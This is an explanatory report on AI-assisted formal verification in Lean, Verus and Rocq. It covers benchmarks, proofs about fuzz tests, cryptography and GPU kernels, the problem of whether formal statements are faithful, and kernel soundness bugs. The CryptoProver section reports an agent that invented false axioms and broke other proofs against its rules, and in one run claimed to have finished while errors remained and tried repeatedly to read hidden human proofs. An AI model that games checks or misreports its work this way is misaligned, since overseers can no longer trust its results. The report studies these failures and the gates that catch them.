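VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of programming tasks in Lean, scores the code, the specification and the proof separately. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) reports the original results, with one attempt per task. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and an adequate specification for 51.0%, but a valid proof for 3.6%. CLEVER, a benchmark from about the same time, has 161 Lean problems and also requires the model to write the specification.

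Newer models alone did not close the gap between passing tests and proving correctness. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* followed two series of models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 20 VERINA tasks. The models had to write code that passes the benchmark's tests and, separately, prove that the reference program meets its specification. The two success rates differed by 75 to 95 percentage points across models up to Claude Opus 4.7.

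Feedback from Lean makes a large difference here, as it does for mathematics. Each task in the vericoding benchmark gives a model a formal specification in Dafny, Verus or Lean and asks for both a program and a proof. Yao (2026) ran current models on 423 of the Lean tasks for a master's thesis at MIT, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*. With the benchmark's original procedure and without extended reasoning, the closed American models did about as well as their predecessors. Scores rose sharply when Yao put the models in an agent loop with a search tool for Mathlib. In that setup, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the tasks, with up to 50 model calls per task.

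The thesis also evaluates more elaborate searches, in which a coordinating model starts several agents and decides which of them should continue. The better version solved more medium-difficulty tasks than the single agent and used less text, but the single agent did better on the hardest tasks, where working without interruption helped. Because the benchmark is nearly solved, Yao calls for harder ones drawn from modern code.

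These scores support the premise that networks can find certificates, but only for small programs whose specifications somebody else has written. Most real software is much larger and has no formal specification.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem used existing tests in place of missing specifications. Many open-source projects have fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. Each has an entry point, a small program that takes any sequence of bytes and passes it to the library. The only requirement is that the program doesn't crash, so nobody has to specify the right output. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests continuously.

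Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 of these libraries. The theorems cover 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A test becomes a theorem in the following way:

1. A compiler turns the library and the entry point into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions.
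2. A formal model in Rocq defines how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory, and how the Linux operating system responds to the program.
3. A variable x replaces the random input. The theorem states that, for every x under 64 MB, the program exits normally when the model runs it on x. This rules out crashes, memory errors such as writing past the end of a buffer, and failures of the checks that programmers put in their own code.
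4. Claude writes a proof, and Rocq checks it.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of them. A proof covers them all by using invariants, as in the Dafny example, but these invariants describe the machine's state. One invariant might be that the address in a certain register never passes the end of the input.

Because the theorem is about compiled code, users don't have to trust the compiler, and nobody has to rewrite the library in a special language. But the proofs are very long. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), a Russian-language news report, gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. A line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so relative to the code these proofs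 are several times as long as seL4's, although they prove much less about the code. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the project's total as 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion, so the total may depend on what is counted.

A program with a reachable crash has no such proof, so trying to prove the theorem also exposes bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. The final theorem applies only to the repaired library, so users of older versions get no guarantee from it.

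The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers the library only as the 239 entry points use it. Functions that they never call could still crash.
- It covers one processor design. Most phones and servers have ARM or x86 processors, and the same source code compiles to different instructions for them.
- It covers programs with a single thread, so it does not rule out errors that occur when parallel threads interfere with each other. Libraries that the program loads while running, and faults in real hardware, are also outside the model.
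- It says nothing about whether the output is right. A decompressor that always returned an empty file would satisfy the theorem.

In two further cases, Claude's proofs covered more than crashes. It proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust, with a Verus proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. To check the description against real Python, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the remaining differences were known edge cases.

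### Other processors, threads and copies

Other projects have already passed some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux process running on an x86 processor, including the program's standard C library. x86 instructions are notably harder to model than RISC-V's but much more widely used. Zellic and V12 combined frontier models with guidance from human experts.

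Gopinathan (2026), in *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, had agents write a multithreaded FizzBuzz program. FizzBuzz is a counting game in which players say "Fizz" for multiples of 3 and "Buzz" for multiples of 5, and programmers have long competed to print its output as fast as possible. The agents' program has 1,053 lines of x86 assembly code, and one Lean theorem covers every byte it prints with up to 64 threads. Its slowest run printed 334 GB per second, compared with a human record of 224 GB per second. A proof is especially useful here because such heavily optimised code is hard to review. Starting from a correct version, the agents could keep changing the program for speed and prove each new version correct.

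Without a model of the machine, one can prove theorems about a copy of the program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate CPython functions from C into Lean line by line. The copies reproduce details such as how C's unsigned numbers wrap around to zero after their maximum. Agents tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second agent reviewed the work. By November 2026 the reviewers had accepted 4,071 functions and the Lean code ran to 613,318 lines, but this covered only 16% of CPython.

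The proofs are about copies of the program, so they apply to the real program only as far as the copies are accurate. Tests support the copies' accuracy but can't prove it, whereas a theorem about a compiled program needs no copy. The project still found real defects. Writing proofs forces an author to say what happens in every odd case, and this work produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash Python or corrupt its memory.

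### False successes in verified cryptography

Cryptographic code has to produce exactly the right numbers as well as avoid crashes. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, built a system called CryptoProver to prove that such code does. Their main target was curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that the messaging app Signal uses. It calculates with numbers modulo a prime P, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by P. The numbers are too long for a single machine register, so the library stores each one in pieces. A typical postcondition in Verus looks like this:

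```rust
ensures as_nat(field_add(a, b)) == (as_nat(a) + as_nat(b)) % P
```

The function `as_nat` turns the pieces back into the number they represent, and `%` gives the remainder. The line therefore means that the library's addition function adds correctly modulo P.

In an early experiment, the team took a version of the library that people had already verified and replaced every proof with `admit()`, Verus's equivalent of Lean's `sorry`. This left 1,178 goals for an agent to prove. After 451 rounds, which took 52.2 hours and cost $1,452, the agent reported success on 97.1% of the checks.

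A manual audit showed that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms that the agent had invented. Ten of those axioms were false. One stated that any bytes are the compressed form of any point on the curve. Another five proofs worked but broke proofs in other modules.

Kleppmann's argument that the checker makes nonsense harmless therefore holds only if the model cannot change what the checker assumes. In a software project, the axioms, specifications and proofs are all text in the same set of files, and the agent could edit them. Its instructions prohibited new axioms and damage to other modules, but no program enforced those two rules, and the agent broke both. A program enforced the rule against changing the specification, and that rule held in all 451 rounds.

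In a fresh session, the model found correct versions of all 11 claims and proved them without inventing axioms, for $45. All the invented axioms that the researchers could trace came from long sessions, in which the model kept rereading a growing record of its own work. The researchers now start each target in a fresh session and check every round with ordinary programs, which they call gates.

| Gate | What it rejects |
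|---|---|
| ADMIT-COUNT | a round that leaves as many goals unproved as before |
| AXIOM-DRIFT | new axioms |
| SPEC-DRIFT | changes to the specification that the agent has to prove |
| SIBLING-VERUS | edits that break the proofs in other files |
| TOOLING-DRIFT | changes to the verifier's settings or to the gates themselves |
| GIT-RECOVERY | reading old versions of the code, which may contain the human proofs |
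| FROZEN-EDIT | changes to files that must stay fixed, such as the trusted library |
| FORBIDDEN-CONSTRUCT | new Verus commands that assume a claim without proof |

For the main experiment, people supplied the specifications of the library's public functions, a trusted library of basic facts, and the order in which to work. The agent wrote the rest, including the specifications of internal functions. Letting the agent write these is safe because Verus checks each function using the specifications of the functions it calls. If an internal specification is false, its proof fails, and if it is too weak, the proof of the public function fails. The agent wrote a false internal specification during the run and corrected it after finding a counterexample, which Verus checked.

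With Claude Fable 5, the run took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99. Verus confirmed 2,031 checks without an error, and the result relied on 48 axioms, all from the trusted library. The agent's proofs were structured differently from the human ones and had about half as many lines. Of its 196 proof functions, 108 had no counterpart in the human version, so the agent wasn't simply reproducing that version from memory.

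The same model also tried the task in Claude Code without the gates and other support. It stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117 and reported that it had finished, but seven errors remained. It had also tried 38 times to look through the project's history and five times to download material, which the sealed environment blocked. The supported run cost less and finished the task, so the gates did more than catch cheating.

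CryptoProver then verified a previously unverified implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher. The older Claude Opus 4.8 did this in 15 minutes for $4.14, using a specification that people had written from the published standard.

The human proof of curve25519-dalek took three people five months, according to its developers. Sun and colleagues point out that this isn't directly comparable with the agent's 11.4 hours, because the agent started with the specifications, the trusted library and a plan. They also developed the gates on this library, so results on an unfamiliar one may be worse. The gates also stop only the kinds of cheating that somebody has thought of.

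### From correct functions to a secure protocol

Even a complete proof of this kind shows only that the functions meet their specifications. It doesn't show that the cryptography is secure, or that an attacker can't learn a key by timing a calculation. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, address the first gap by applying a Google DeepMind system to libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol.

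Their theorems cover the protocol's security properties, including forward secrecy (stealing a user's current keys doesn't reveal earlier messages) and post-compromise security (a conversation becomes secure again some time after such a theft). The proofs apply to the unmodified library as machine code for 64-bit ARM processors, the kind in most phones. They are the first to connect security guarantees for a whole protocol to the code of a widely used implementation.

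People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and then other agents searched for proofs without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the specification people had approved, so the proving agents could not change the goal. They produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. Users still have to trust the specifications and the model of the processor, which are much shorter at about 26,000 lines but still take a lot of work to review.

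### Checking the programs that run on graphics processors

Neural networks run on GPU kernels, short programs that thousands of threads on a graphics processor execute together. (These are unrelated to the kernels of proof assistants or operating systems.) Experts write the fastest kernels by hand in low-level code, and language models now generate kernels faster than people can check them. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that verifies such kernels in Lean.

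Here the specification is an ordinary program. Every operation has a simple, slow version in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for neural networks, and the fast kernel must give the same result. If S is the PyTorch version, the theorem has this form:

for every input x and every machine state that holds x in the agreed place, the kernel finishes without a fault and leaves S(x) in the output area.

The condition on the machine state is the precondition, and the rest is the postcondition.

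The threads cause the most difficulty. In one example, a language model wrote a kernel of about 300 lines that multiplies two matrices. Its threads copy a slab of the data into shared memory, read it, and then copy in the next slab. Before the next slab is copied in, the kernel needs a barrier, an instruction that makes all the threads wait for each other. The kernel lacked one there, so a thread could overwrite data that another was still reading. This error, a data race, can get past every test because the reads may happen to finish in time on a particular chip.

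LARK's model runs threads one after another between barriers, because a proof that considered every order in which thousands of threads might act would be impossibly long. This simplification is valid only if the threads do not interfere with each other's data, so LARK first requires a proof that they don't for each kernel. For the faulty kernel, the proof failed and gave a counterexample in which two threads accessed the same memory cell. Once a kernel passes this check, an agent divides it into segments, and Lean confirms that the divided version is equivalent to the original. Agents then prove that each segment matches its part of the PyTorch program.

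People wrote and checked the model of the processor and its operations in advance, once for each programming language, so they don't have to review each new kernel. On a benchmark called KernelCraft, the open model GLM 5.3 produced fully verified kernels for 10 of the 12 basic tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for all five tasks that combine several operations. LARK rejected every kernel the team had deliberately broken. Of ten kernels picked at random from popular software for running language models, it verified nine and found a real data race in the tenth.

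LARK models numbers as exact, but a real GPU rounds them. In exact arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 1. In the usual 32-bit format, the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000, and the result is 0. A kernel can therefore have a valid proof and still lose accuracy if it adds numbers in a bad order. The model's memory is also unlimited, so the theorem doesn't rule out writes outside the space the program has reserved. Developers still have to test for rounding errors and guard against such writes by other means.

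## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

When Lean or Dafny accepts a proof, the proof fits its formal statement, but that statement may not be the one people had in mind. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* describes this match between statement and intent as the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee. The premise that people can state the goal exactly therefore depends on how often formal statements are wrong and how easily someone can notice the error.

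### Small slips in short statements

Kevin Buzzard, who leads the Imperial College project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog. In slightly different notation, it looks like this:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 2 < n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers, but ℕ, Lean's type of natural numbers, includes 0. A formal statement that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers in Lean is false, because taking a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0. Lean still accepts the definition, because a false statement can be well formed. The correct version requires a, b and c to be greater than 0.

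This mistake is fairly harmless. Nobody can prove a false statement, and the failure sends people back to look at it. A slip that makes a statement true for a trivial reason does more damage. Take the theorem that for every n there is a prime at least as large as n, and write `→` ("if … then") where `∧` ("and") should be:

```lean
theorem big_prime (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n ≤ p → p.Prime :=
  ⟨2, fun _ => Nat.prime_two⟩
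```

The statement now means that there is a number p that is prime if it is at least n. Since 2 is always prime, p = 2 works for every n, and Lean accepts the one-line proof. The theorem no longer implies that there are infinitely many primes.

Specifications of programs have the same weakness. Someone who wants a sorting method might require only that the output be in order:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
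  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

This method ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, so Dafny accepts the method. The specification lacks the line `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, which requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.

### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

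A mathematician who knows Lean can check the Fermat statement in a minute, because it uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Other theorems use concepts that Mathlib doesn't contain yet. Somebody has to define these first, and readers then have to check the definitions as well as the statement. Buzzard's post mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry. The statement alone depends on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

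The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement is part of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and the file containing it imports over 250,000 lines. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter to the statement, including those of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that fit none of the general families. As of November 2026, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups.

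Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition had replaced one of the sporadic groups with something else, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. The proof is weaker evidence against errors that make the list too long. If the definition of one family accidentally covered every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept it. Specialists could rule this out by reading the 5,600 lines, a far smaller task than reading the proof.

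### Lean code without the main theorem

A formal statement can also be correct but express a different result from the one the paper claims. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code. By the count on Xena, the code for around 38 of these, or 13%, does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open in commutative algebra since 1960. The headline theorem in its Lean code is instead the paper's Corollary 5.4, a different result that Buzzard calls impressive.

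OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published the papers while some formalizations were still incomplete. The 13% is therefore not an error rate for translation into Lean. It does show that a paper can come with Lean code even though Lean has not checked its main theorem. By mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the Lean statement with the paper's for many of the other papers, though Buzzard saw no reason to expect mismatches. Whether the two statements match is the first of four questions that he recommends asking about any Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it.

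### Is the theorem true, and is the paper's proof right?

Even if the formal statement matches the main theorem, a Lean proof of it shows only that the theorem is true, not that the proof printed in the paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*.

One example uses the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, was asked to turn a wrong proof, written for the test, into a Lean proof. The wrong proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and states that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. The model used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the argument the model was supposed to translate is still wrong.

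Such substitutions happen because the model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts a proof of the stated theorem, and nothing in that loop compares the steps with the original. If the original argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it. *FaithformBench* (2026) calls this failure "silent correction" and notes that existing translators often produce provable output from invalid input. This matters most to people who use Lean to check a chatbot's reasoning step by step, since a translator that corrects the reasoning hides the errors they are looking for. A translator can also turn a correct step into a false formal statement, which *FaithformBench* calls "error induction".

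Bastounis and colleagues apply the distinction to one of the best-known AI results of 2026. In September OpenAI announced a proof that, under the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, a flow that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a written proof and a Lean formalization, which GPT-6 Astra completed in a further 17 hours. According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence that the result is correct.

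Bastounis and colleagues compared passages of the written proof with the Lean code and found two clear mismatches. The first concerns an estimate for undoing a certain derivative. In the written proof, controlling m derivatives of the answer F₁ takes m + 4 derivatives of the input F. The corresponding Lean theorems need m + 5. The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series:

1. The written proof breaks F into waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of wave k shrinks at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m + 4).
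2. Undoing the derivative costs at most one power of |k|, and taking m derivatives of the answer costs m more. This leaves 1/|k|³.
3. In two dimensions, the number of waves with |k| near r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r/r³ = 1/r², which is finite.

The Lean code uses a general-purpose lemma that leaves 1/|k|⁴ instead and requires one more derivative of F. The Lean proof still works because F is smooth, meaning that it has derivatives of every order. The stronger estimate in the paper is also correct, by the calculation above.

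The second mismatch is larger. To show that two solutions of the same problem are identical, the written proof bounds a term involving the pressure. That bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the bound in Lean also depends on how quickly that difference varies from place to place. The written proof cites a published theorem about the Riesz transform operator, but the Lean proof uses a simpler special case of that theorem and another inequality. Neither bound directly implies the other, so checking the Lean version provides no evidence for the paper's version.

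Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof contains an error, and neither mismatch is one. They conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, though they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. Someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can rely on the Lean proof and treat the paper as an explanation of it. A mathematician who wants to reuse an estimate from the paper can't do the same, because Lean may never have checked that estimate. Bastounis and colleagues add that people often prove such theorems mainly to learn techniques that apply elsewhere, and few people will learn them from millions of lines of Lean.

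### A faithful answer to a disputed question

OpenAI's theorem raised another dispute that no audit of the Lean code could settle. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving the Navier–Stokes problem, and its official description from 2000 has four versions, A to D. OpenAI proved version C, which allows an external force to act on the fluid, and version D. Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can break down without such a force. Ten days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to that case.

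Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that the Clay problem is settled but "the most important problem is unsolved". Other mathematicians quoted in the article defend the force. Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach, points out that every known fluid is subject to some external force. But the force in OpenAI's proof is highly contrived and unlike anything in nature.

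OpenAI's announcement disclosed the force and named the versions it proved. OpenAI had assigned different versions to different groups of agents. A search of that kind tends to settle whichever version is easiest, and the people who wrote the official problem 26 years earlier had not expected the difference between versions to matter so much. The goal was exact and the proof met it, but many experts no longer thought it was the right goal.

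### Whether a program can always translate faithfully

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. In their example, a textbook author takes an equation in a number n and some unknowns, and lets N be the least n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. Such an n may not exist. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

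If the equation is 2x = n, then n = 0 has the solution x = 0 and n = 1 has none, so N = 1, r = 1/2, and both sides of the remark equal 9/4. But if the equation is x + y = n, every n has the solution x = n, y = 0, so there is no N, and the remark refers to an r that does not exist. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must refuse to translate the second text.

Lean can accept a formal statement about the least element of a set even when the set is empty. Mathlib's function `sInf` returns the least element of a nonempty set of natural numbers and, by convention, 0 for the empty set. A translation that uses `sInf` therefore gives N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean confirms that 4 = 1 + 2 + 1. By similar conventions, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by 0 gives 0.

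To refuse in exactly the right cases, a translator would have to decide whether N exists. Deciding whether the equation has a solution for even a single n is in general as hard as the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. But the translator must determine whether any of infinitely many values of n leaves the equation without a solution. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for equations with nine or more unknowns, this is impossible in general even for a machine that can solve the halting problem. By adding further conditions of the form "for every" and "there is", they construct ever harder examples, without limit. In this sense, they call faithful translation harder than any computational problem.

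The proof applies to a translator that must answer correctly for every possible text. It does not rule out one that sometimes reports that it can't tell, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that translators will have to do this. A person translating by hand would face the same undecidable cases. One can also question their standard of faithfulness. A careful translator could write the remark as a conditional, "if N is the least such number and r = 1/(N + 1), then …". Lean can prove this whether or not N exists, and a reader can see that the existence of N is an assumption. Bastounis and colleagues would not count this translation as faithful when N does not exist, even though it would not mislead anybody.

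The mistakes people have found in practice have simpler causes, such as overlooking that ℕ includes 0 or proving Corollary 5.4 instead of the main theorem. Finding them doesn't require solving an undecidable problem.

### Ways to audit a statement

People outside academic mathematics increasingly use Lean to show that their proofs are correct. On the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) recalled two cases in which complete outsiders proved theorems and mathematicians refereed their unreadable proofs. Rute argued that anyone who encourages outsiders to use Lean instead should also give them good guidance. Several methods can help a reader decide whether to trust a formal statement.

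Reviewed libraries reduce how much a reader has to check. Human reviewers have already checked the definitions in Mathlib, and many later proofs depend on them, so somebody is likely to notice a wrong one. A statement that uses only these definitions may take a few lines. But Mathlib doesn't cover everything, as the classification of finite simple groups shows. Errors in a shared library also spread, and Bastounis and colleagues warn that one mistranslated statement in Mathlib could undermine every result that builds on it.

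**Separate statement files** stop a prover from changing the goal. The author puts the definitions and the theorem in a short file, with `sorry` in place of the proof, and people review that file. A program then confirms that the finished proof proves exactly that statement. CryptoProver's first experiment supports this kind of protection, because the agent kept the program-enforced rule against changing the specification but broke two rules that no program enforced. If the file was wrong when people approved it, though, the prover will prove the wrong statement.

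**Sanity lemmas** are small consequences that should follow if a definition or statement is right. In the textbook example, one such lemma is that the equation has no solution for N. For x + y = n, the `sInf` translation gives N = 0, and x = y = 0 is a solution, so the lemma is false and the attempt to prove it exposes the problem. The faulty theorem about primes fails a similar test, because nobody can derive from it that some prime is at least 10. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) turns this idea into an automatic measure based on a formal statement's consequences. It reports that the measure works better than the usual tests of whether a statement compiles, resembles a reference version, or can be proved by a prover. Testing provability catches false statements, but it cannot distinguish a true but unintended statement from the intended one.

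**Tests on examples** do the same for program specifications. The tester lists some outputs that the specification should accept and some that it should reject. For a sorting method with the input 2, 1, 2, the right output is 1, 2, 2. The table shows which outputs each of four possible specifications accepts.

| The output must be in order and … | 1, 2, 2 | empty list | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
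| (no other condition) | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| have the same length as the input | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| have the same length and the same set of values | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| contain each value as often as the input does | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |

Only the last specification is right. A tester who tried only the correct output would have accepted all four, so wrong outputs are needed to expose the other three. AlphaProof Nexus's check on the first terms of each number sequence was this kind of test, as was Anthropic's comparison of its formal description of Python with the real language. Such tests are easy to run, but they can't cover every case.

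**Back-translation** has a model turn the formal statement back into ordinary language, so that a person can compare it with the original without reading Lean. The comparison is only reliable if the back-translation is faithful, and Bastounis and colleagues object that someone still has to establish this, which is the original problem in reverse. Kleppmann expects the difficulty of verifying software to move from proofs to specifications as proofs become easier to produce. He suggests that AI could translate specifications between formal and natural language, and considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable.

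In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 declarations that Lean accepted. Meta had relied mainly on other AI models to check that the translations were faithful. According to Bastounis and colleagues, members of the Lean community soon disputed the result. Jack McCarthy looked at one book, for which Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements, and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the successful part of an algebraic geometry book, about 60%, was exactly what Mathlib already contained. These are forum comments on single books, not a systematic audit, but the AI checkers should have easily spotted a failure on that scale.

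Models have since become better at this. Anthropic's agents, for example, caught several false statements during the Fermat project. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about each of the two Navier–Stokes passages, it described the mismatch in detail in just over three minutes. But they had told it which passage to examine and that they suspected a mistranslation, so this doesn't show how many mismatches it would miss unprompted.

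New benchmarks try to measure how well automated judges do. *MathAtlas* (2026), which draws on graduate-level mathematics, counts a translation as correct only if it compiles and keeps the meaning. To test the judges, it includes 200 translations that compile, each labeled for whether it matches the original. The benchmark in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) has 460 items with 4,982 links between phrases of the original and parts of the formal version. A judge has to find the links and decide whether each one preserves the meaning. A human reviewer could then look directly at a doubtful phrase, such as "positive whole numbers" next to `ℕ`. Feng and colleagues found that models have difficulty recovering links that depend on context, such as a definition or convention given elsewhere in the text.

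## The trusted base when machines search for its flaws

A proof checker can accept a faulty proof of a false formal statement, even when the statement expresses exactly what people meant. Proof assistants rarely made this mistake over the years, but in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and they found some in proof checkers.

### What a Lean theorem rests on

The trusted base of a Lean theorem is everything that has to be right for an accepted theorem to be true. It includes the statement, the axioms, the kernel and the machinery that runs the kernel.

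Lean's three standard axioms are `propext` (statements that imply each other are equal), `Quot.sound` (which lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal) and `Classical.choice` (a form of the axiom of choice). Lean adds them to a logic called type theory, whereas most mathematicians learned set theory. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which B. Werner translates ordinary set theory into this kind of type theory, and a version of the type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. Roughly, a contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore be a contradiction in that extended set theory.

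The compiler is part of the trusted base only when a proof uses native evaluation. Normally the kernel works out a calculation by unfolding definitions one step at a time. The tactic `native_decide` instead compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and adds the result as an axiom. This is much faster, but the theorem then depends on the compiler too.

The kernel is a compiled program, so it depends on a working processor and on a runtime, the software that manages memory and does arithmetic on large numbers. Programs written in Lean also depend on the runtime, and Gopinathan found a bug there that affected the verified version of zlib. Ten agents had built and verified that version without human help, according to *who watches the watchers* on kirancodes.me.

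A Lean file can also attack the checker, because tactics can run arbitrary code while Lean processes the file. That code could alter the memory in which the kernel is working. The Lean Language Reference therefore distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead, and it recommends stricter checks as the risk grows. For everyday work, the blue check marks beside a theorem in the editor are enough. The list of axioms a proof uses exposes gaps and added assumptions. To deter simple attacks, the reference recommends lean4checker, which runs finished proofs through the kernel again.

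For proofs that may be malicious, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a challenge file with the statement, a solution file with the proof, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator runs the untrusted code in a sandbox, which limits what that code can do to the rest of the computer. It exports the proof as plain data and passes it to the kernel and, optionally, to a second kernel called nanoda.

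### Why a strong proposer strains a checker

Suppose that each wrong candidate has a probability q of slipping past the checker. The chance that at least one of n wrong candidates gets through is then

1 − (1 − q)^n.

The same formula explains why a weak proposer can succeed with enough attempts, but here more attempts make a false acceptance more likely. If q, the chance that a wrong candidate is accepted, is one in a million, then 100 wrong candidates give about a 0.01% chance of at least one false acceptance. A million give a 63% chance. With 80 million, one for each of AlphaProof's practice statements, a false acceptance is practically certain.

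A second checker helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If each checker accepts one in a million wrong candidates, both accept only one in a trillion, so the chance that any of a million wrong candidates gets past both is about one in a million.

A kernel bug is a fixed gap in the checks, though, not a random error. Most wrong proofs are still rejected, but one that fits the gap passes every time. Someone making honest mistakes may not hit the gap for years, while someone searching for it has to find it only once. A network rewarded for such a proof in training would also repeat what worked. But developers can close a gap for good once they know about it, so it matters who finds it first.

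### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, made with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove it. The file contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Leonardo de Moura (2026) explains that the file exploited two unrelated bugs.

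Lean's bug concerned data types that refer to themselves through another type, such as a tree made of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites such a nested definition into a plainer one and checks that. Some types take a parameter that never appears in their data. The rewriting dropped these parameters, so the kernel never checked the expressions a file supplied for them. A malformed expression there could make the kernel accept a proof of `False`, from which every other statement follows.

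Chris Bailey wrote nanoda separately, in Rust, and it did check that position. But the older version had a gap in how it checked projections (expressions that take one component out of a structure, such as the first coordinate of a pair), so it wrongly accepted the malformed expression in Kumar's file.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` on July 28, and Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the report. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the bug in nanoda a week earlier. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

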